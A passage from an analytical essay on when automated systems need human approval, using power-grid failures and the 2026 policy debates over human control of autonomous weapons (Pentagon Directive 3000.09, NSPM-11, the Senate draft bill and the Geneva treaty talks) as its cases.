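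A decision that people have time to consider can also become urgent during an emergency. FirstEnergy's operators could have spent several minutes considering whether to cut off customers, but not the whole hour. One solution is to let people decide until a set limit is reached, then have an automatic scheme act. FirstEnergy had no scheme around Cleveland that cut off customers when voltage fell too low. With one, the operators could have chosen which districts to disconnect while they had time, and the scheme would have acted if they did nothing.

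For a request to disable a safety system, the default should be the opposite. If nobody answers, the system stays on.

### Does approval add more errors than it removes?

Approval takes time, and the person giving it may be wrong. On 8 September 2011 a technician in Arizona skipped part of a procedure while switching equipment at a substation. A major line disconnected, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. The operators in Spain, by contrast, considered their steps to counter the swings and followed the agreed procedure, but those steps helped to raise the voltage.

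Whether approval is worthwhile depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Let e be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions the person stops and H the harm one would do. Let D be the cost of waiting, b the share of sound actions the person refuses by mistake and B the cost of each such refusal. Approval is worth having if:

ecH > D + (1 − e)bB

Suppose maintenance software asks to disable a pressure shutdown for an hour. Two per cent of such requests are wrong, and each wrong one causes $10 million of damage on average if it goes ahead. A supervisor who catches half of them prevents an expected loss of $100,000 per request. If waiting for approval costs $5,000, and the supervisor wrongly refuses one sound request in 20 at a cost of $20,000 each, approval costs about $6,000 per request. It would still be worth requiring if the supervisor caught only 3 per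 cent of the wrong requests.

For a relay, the result is reversed. If one disconnection in 1,000 is a mistake that costs $1 million, a person who catches half the mistakes saves an average of $500 per disconnection. But waiting ten seconds for that person during a real short circuit could destroy a transformer worth $3 million.

Whether to require approval is harder to decide when restoring power, because people are without electricity while operators think. If a step has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing the network and losing two hours, it adds an expected six minutes to the outage. A check that halves the risk saves three of those minutes, so it is worth doing if it takes two minutes but not if it takes five.

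The objection is therefore right about fast protective actions and routine adjustments, and it is a good reason to keep approvals rare enough for a supervisor to read each request. It is much weaker against requiring approval to disable safety systems, because the possible harm is so large that even a mediocre check is worthwhile.

Companies can also reduce human error. Software could have checked the Arizona technician's sequence and blocked the next step until the technician completed the missing one. In Spain, a simulation of how reconnecting the lines would affect the voltage might have warned the operators before they acted. The person who approves a bypass should not be the one under pressure to finish the job. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl ran a test with several of the reactor's protective systems switched off, and it ended in nuclear power's worst accident.

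### Practising without the software

When software fails or an operator stops it, people need another way to run the equipment. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A company that had removed its manual switches, or no longer had staff who knew how to use them, would have taken longer.

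Spain and Portugal had restoration plans too, but some power stations that were supposed to start without outside electricity had trouble doing so. Voice links failed at local network companies and power stations, although the main grid operators' links kept working. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended realistic start-up tests every three years, joint training at least as often, and phone and data links that work for 24 hours without the public network. These recommendations are voluntary as well.

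Testing a power station's ability to start is expensive and can put stress on the equipment, so doing it every three years is sensible. But three years is a long time for a person to remember an emergency procedure, and some of the staff will have changed jobs by then. Short simulator sessions every few months could keep operators in practice, including some in which the alarms stop working and nobody tells them.

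## What human control do governments now require of weapons?

American policy requires human judgment at some stage, realistic testing, and, for certain weapons, approval from senior officials. Neither the United States nor any treaty requires a person to approve every attack by a weapon. Other governments pushed for an international rule in 2026, but in November they got only two more years of talks.

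### What the American directive demands

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and describes how a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own can be approved. It has no rule that a human operator must be in the loop, although a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the Washington news site NOTUS. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision as a Pentagon official, said at its release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

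Three officials must approve the weapon at each of two stages, before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The third official is the research chief at the first stage and the purchasing chief at the second.

In the first round they check the design. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. The plan for using it must account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. In the second round they check the evidence, including tests against an enemy who interferes. Operators must understand the weapon's limits and know how to switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it doesn't behave as intended. Lawyers review the weapon in both rounds.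 If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the process starts again, though the directive doesn't define "substantially".

Many weapons never reach these officials, because the directive exempts several kinds.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot chose | No |
| A crewed ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew can stop it | No |
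| The same kind of gun defending an uncrewed ship, with an operator who can stop it | No |
| A drone that searches an area for missile launchers and attacks them | Yes |
| A gun that fires by itself at people approaching a base | Yes |

The exemption for defensive guns covers only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The directive therefore separates weapons that attack objects from weapons that attack people, as the ICRC wants a treaty to do. But the directive uses this distinction only to determine who has to approve a weapon, and officials may still approve one that attacks people.

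The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for the waiver. The testing rules still apply to weapons that receive a waiver and to those exempt from the review. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and check that the software's safety features still work after later changes.

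The directive gives no maximum error rate. It calls for the armed forces to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires carries some risk of hitting the wrong target. But officials could accept one wrong target in 1,000 attacks or one in 50, and either could satisfy the text. The quality of the testing therefore matters a great deal, and the administration has asked Congress to cut the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

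It is also hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed such a weapon, or every proposal had fitted an exemption. In August 2023 a defence official said that the process had started but the details were classified. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. The text doesn't confirm this, because it allows officials to approve such a weapon without having to announce it.

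### The missing update

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive therefore fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have finished one privately, since the memorandum doesn't require publication. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to American policy.

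The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives some idea of what an update might contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would meet that standard. An officer who reviewed yesterday's attacks and corrected the settings for tomorrow would arguably meet it too, because the definition doesn't require anyone to act before the weapon fires.

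The memorandum is more specific about control over suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement matches the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic, but it does not affect whether an operator can stop a drone.

NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent ban, though a classified annex, due within the same 90 days, may contain one.

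Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. He has asked Defense Secretary Hegseth what the update will change. Horowitz is less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is less justified for weapons that mostly endanger civilians on the other side.

On 28 September Hegseth also told the Pentagon to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and not to repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must also weigh the danger of delay, and that the rules for using these weapons stay the same. Faster review makes sense for weapons that shoot down drones, because soldiers may die while they wait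 for them, but it would be harder to defend for weapons that search for people.

Vincent reports that the organisers of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command were to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December and discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of the month. The Pentagon may therefore decide how to organise these forces before the public knows what rules on autonomy they will follow.

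### What the targeting doctrine adds

In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, the Joint Staff foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. It also warns that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV published.

The doctrine also warns staff not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

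The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The accuracy of these claims depends on what counts as a critical decision and what counts as AI. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode chooses what to shoot at without anyone's approval. The first claim is false if firing the gun is a critical decision, and otherwise it doesn't cover every decision to fire. The second claim might be true if officials don't count the gun's older software as AI.

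Directive 3000.09 does not forbid the Pentagon from having people monitor attacks instead of approving them, though the change would require tests and perhaps a senior review. Doctrine is not an approval for any weapon, and the next defense secretary would not be bound by a statement to a reporter.

### What Congress might make law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Most of the language came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for these weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

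According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and add several duties:

- operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end an attack and take manual control;
- the weapon must send them enough data to monitor it;
- the armed forces must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- the Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

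The first of these could have a large effect, depending on how lawyers interpret it. Nobody can supervise a drone that has lost its radio link. Under a strict interpretation, such a drone would have to stop searching for a target, and the United States would have to give up drones that hunt missile launchers far behind the front, the weapon with the strongest military case. A looser interpretation would require only that operators can intervene while the link works. The draft also repeats the directive's standard of human judgment without defining it.

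The duty to keep records would help whichever reading is adopted. Investigators in Ukraine and Libya could not establish who had chosen a drone's target, and stored targeting data might have helped them find out. Recording near misses would also help, because if a weapon nearly attacks the wrong target 20 times for each time it actually does, a database of near misses will reveal a fault much sooner than a count of deaths.

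The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

None of this had become law by 17 November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9, but a motion in July to bring it to the Senate floor failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212, and staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The Pentagon's temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

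If Congress has not passed a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the committee, so the provisions could well return. The president could still veto a bill that contains them.

### Ban some weapons, regulate the others

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Since 2014, member states have increasingly discussed a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting their targets, the area they search and how long they operate.

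Governments and campaigners disagree about which weapons belong in the first tier. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and all autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. The governments' expert group chose a narrower test based on whether a weapon can comply with international humanitarian law. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) criticizes the group's draft for not addressing weapons that target people as a separate category.

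A drone that searches for tanks in an empty desert would probably fall into the second tier under any of these proposals. The ICRC would ban a drone that searches for soldiers between the trenches in eastern Ukraine, but under the expert group's test, a government could keep it by arguing that its software recognises wounded or surrendering soldiers.

China has proposed a much narrower ban. In a 2018 position paper, it described the weapons that concern it as lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A weapon with a working off switch would not fit that description. China could support a ban in these terms without giving up any weapon that an army is known to have fielded. In 2022 it proposed separating unacceptable from acceptable autonomous weapons, which resembles the two tiers, but it described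 the unacceptable ones in much the same way as before.

### What the experts agreed in September

In March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The phrase combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control", but "context appropriate" doesn't specify how much of either is required.

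The group finished in the early hours of 5 September with a text that every member could accept. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Negotiators removed four things to reach agreement, and Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

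The final text no longer mentions the *design and development* of weapons. A state that accepted it would have duties when using a weapon but not when building one. But years before a war, engineers make many of the choices that determine whether a person can intervene, such as whether the weapon can receive a recall signal.

It also refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, while human rights law, which generally allows police to kill only to protect life, also applies in peacetime. The change weakens the text as a guide to the use of autonomous guns at borders or prisons.

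*Ethical considerations* and *predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability* were also deleted. The second deletion is the oddest from an American point of view, because Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to use technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and lists "reliable" and "traceable" among its principles for AI. Human Rights Watch does not say which state asked for which deletion. If the United States did want these words removed, it was refusing to promise other countries something it already demands of its own forces. One possible reason is that a government can waive its own policy in an emergency, whereas under a treaty other states could accuse it of a breach.

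### Two more years

The members of the convention held their five-yearly conference in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, citing Reuters.

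Under the compromise, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. A new protocol to the convention would bind the states that joined it, unlike a political declaration. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regrets that states failed to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate one, according to another Anews report.

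Nakamitsu has a point, because the new mandate is for an instrument, whereas the earlier one was only for "elements" of one. But the group still works by consensus, so the states that blocked negotiations in November can block a binding protocol in 2028.

Counts of how many states support a treaty vary widely because they measure different things.

| States | What they supported in 2026 |
|---|---|
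| 163 | A resolution in a General Assembly committee in October, calling for negotiations on an instrument |
| 130 | A binding instrument in principle, by the campaigners' count in August |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time, at the November conference |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations, by September; 70 of them were members of the convention |

The first number is the largest partly because a General Assembly resolution commits a state to very little. In December 2024 the full Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States did not oppose that resolution but voted against the next one in 2025.

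Britain has adopted much of the campaigners' language but has not supported the new treaty they want. Its 2022 policy on military AI opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful human involvement, suited to the context, throughout their life cycle. British diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is an adequate basis for ensuring that involvement.

### Is existing law enough?

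Russia and the United States argue that existing law covers these weapons, and they are right that a state is responsible for its army's unlawful attacks, whichever weapon the army used. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Le Poidevin that other states still see possible gaps in accountability.

A stronger argument for a treaty is that existing law mostly sets the result an army must aim for and leaves the method open. It requires feasible precautions, but does not limit the area a drone may search or specify whether a person must be able to call it back. One army might limit a drone to ten minutes and another let it fly all night, and both could claim to comply. A treaty could replace such disputes with an explicit rule that a commander can read before an attack.

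The September text would do this only in part. Its first tier restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which adds little because using such a weapon is already unlawful. The American and Russian objection is therefore quite convincing against that tier. It is much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would rule out some weapons that might comply, on the grounds that no army should take that risk with people's lives. If the experts want the new instrument to change what armies do, they will have to write specific limits into the second tier.

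### Definitions, proof and the veto

Opponents also object that states can't regulate what they have not defined. This objection has been weaker since September, when all the members accepted a description of these weapons. The problem is still real for cases like Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. A treaty could settle such cases explicitly, for instance by requiring an operator to select each target again once a group has scattered.

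The difficulty of verification is a better objection, since outsiders can't see whether a drone needs human approval to fire. Supporters can answer that humanitarian law is hard to verify too, and armies still train soldiers to follow it. A treaty could also require members to store targeting data and give it to investigators after a suspected breach, much as the Senate draft would require the Pentagon to keep it. A state determined to cheat could delete the data, but the requirement could make an honest state's denial more believable and would give military lawyers a reason to insist on good records. The wording on traceability that the experts removed in September would have been a natural basis for this requirement.

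The need for consensus is the main practical obstacle. If each of the convention's 128 members were 99 per cent likely to accept a text and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. States don't decide independently, and most will not block a text over a small objection, but diplomats who need everyone's agreement still have to write a text that the most reluctant state will accept.

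Requiring consensus also has an advantage, because any text that passes has the consent of the states that build the most weapons, including the United States, Russia and China. A majority vote could produce stronger rules that none of them would follow.

### A treaty without the major powers

States that want binding rules have at least two ways around the veto. One is article 8 of the convention, under which a state can propose a new protocol and the UN secretary-general must ask every member for its view. If a majority agrees, currently 65 states, a negotiating conference follows, open to members and non-members. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the November conference failed. The 70 members that already support negotiations would be enough to convene the negotiating conference.

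It may not remove the veto, though. Under Article 8, such a conference adopts a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend, insist on consensus again and block the final text.

The other way is to negotiate outside the convention. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Willing states could also write a treaty themselves, as Canada and others did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. In den Bosch described a breakaway treaty as a risk if the Geneva talks fail, while campaigners see it as a reasonable second choice.

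The record of such treaties is mixed. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but more than 150 countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. Five of Russia's neighbours have decided to leave it, which suggests that a breakaway treaty is weakest among countries close to a threatening state that has not joined.

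A strong treaty with few military powers could do more good than a weak one with all of them, depending on the share of autonomous attacks its members carry out. Suppose a weak treaty binds the states that carry out 90 per cent of autonomous attacks and prevents 5 per cent of their wrongful attacks. If wrongful attacks are spread in proportion to all autonomous attacks, it prevents 4.5 per cent of the world's total. A strong treaty that prevents half of its members' wrongful attacks would prevent 5 per cent of the world's total if those members carry out a tenth of all autonomous attacks, but only 1 per cent if they carry out a fiftieth.

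A strong treaty might also affect states outside it. Members could refuse to export guidance modules or cameras for banned weapons. Officers from Belgium, a NATO member that backed the November proposal, would have to ask whether they could join an operation that used American weapons forbidden by Belgian law. A written rule would also make it easier for members to condemn an attack. But drone parts are cheap and widely sold, so export limits would probably only slow a determined army.

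States that want a treaty could keep working with the expert group until 2028 while preparing a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations if the group fails. Russia and the United States might accept firmer language in Geneva to keep the talks in a forum where they have a veto. But the threat of moving the talks will have little effect on them if they expect to ignore whatever treaty the others write.
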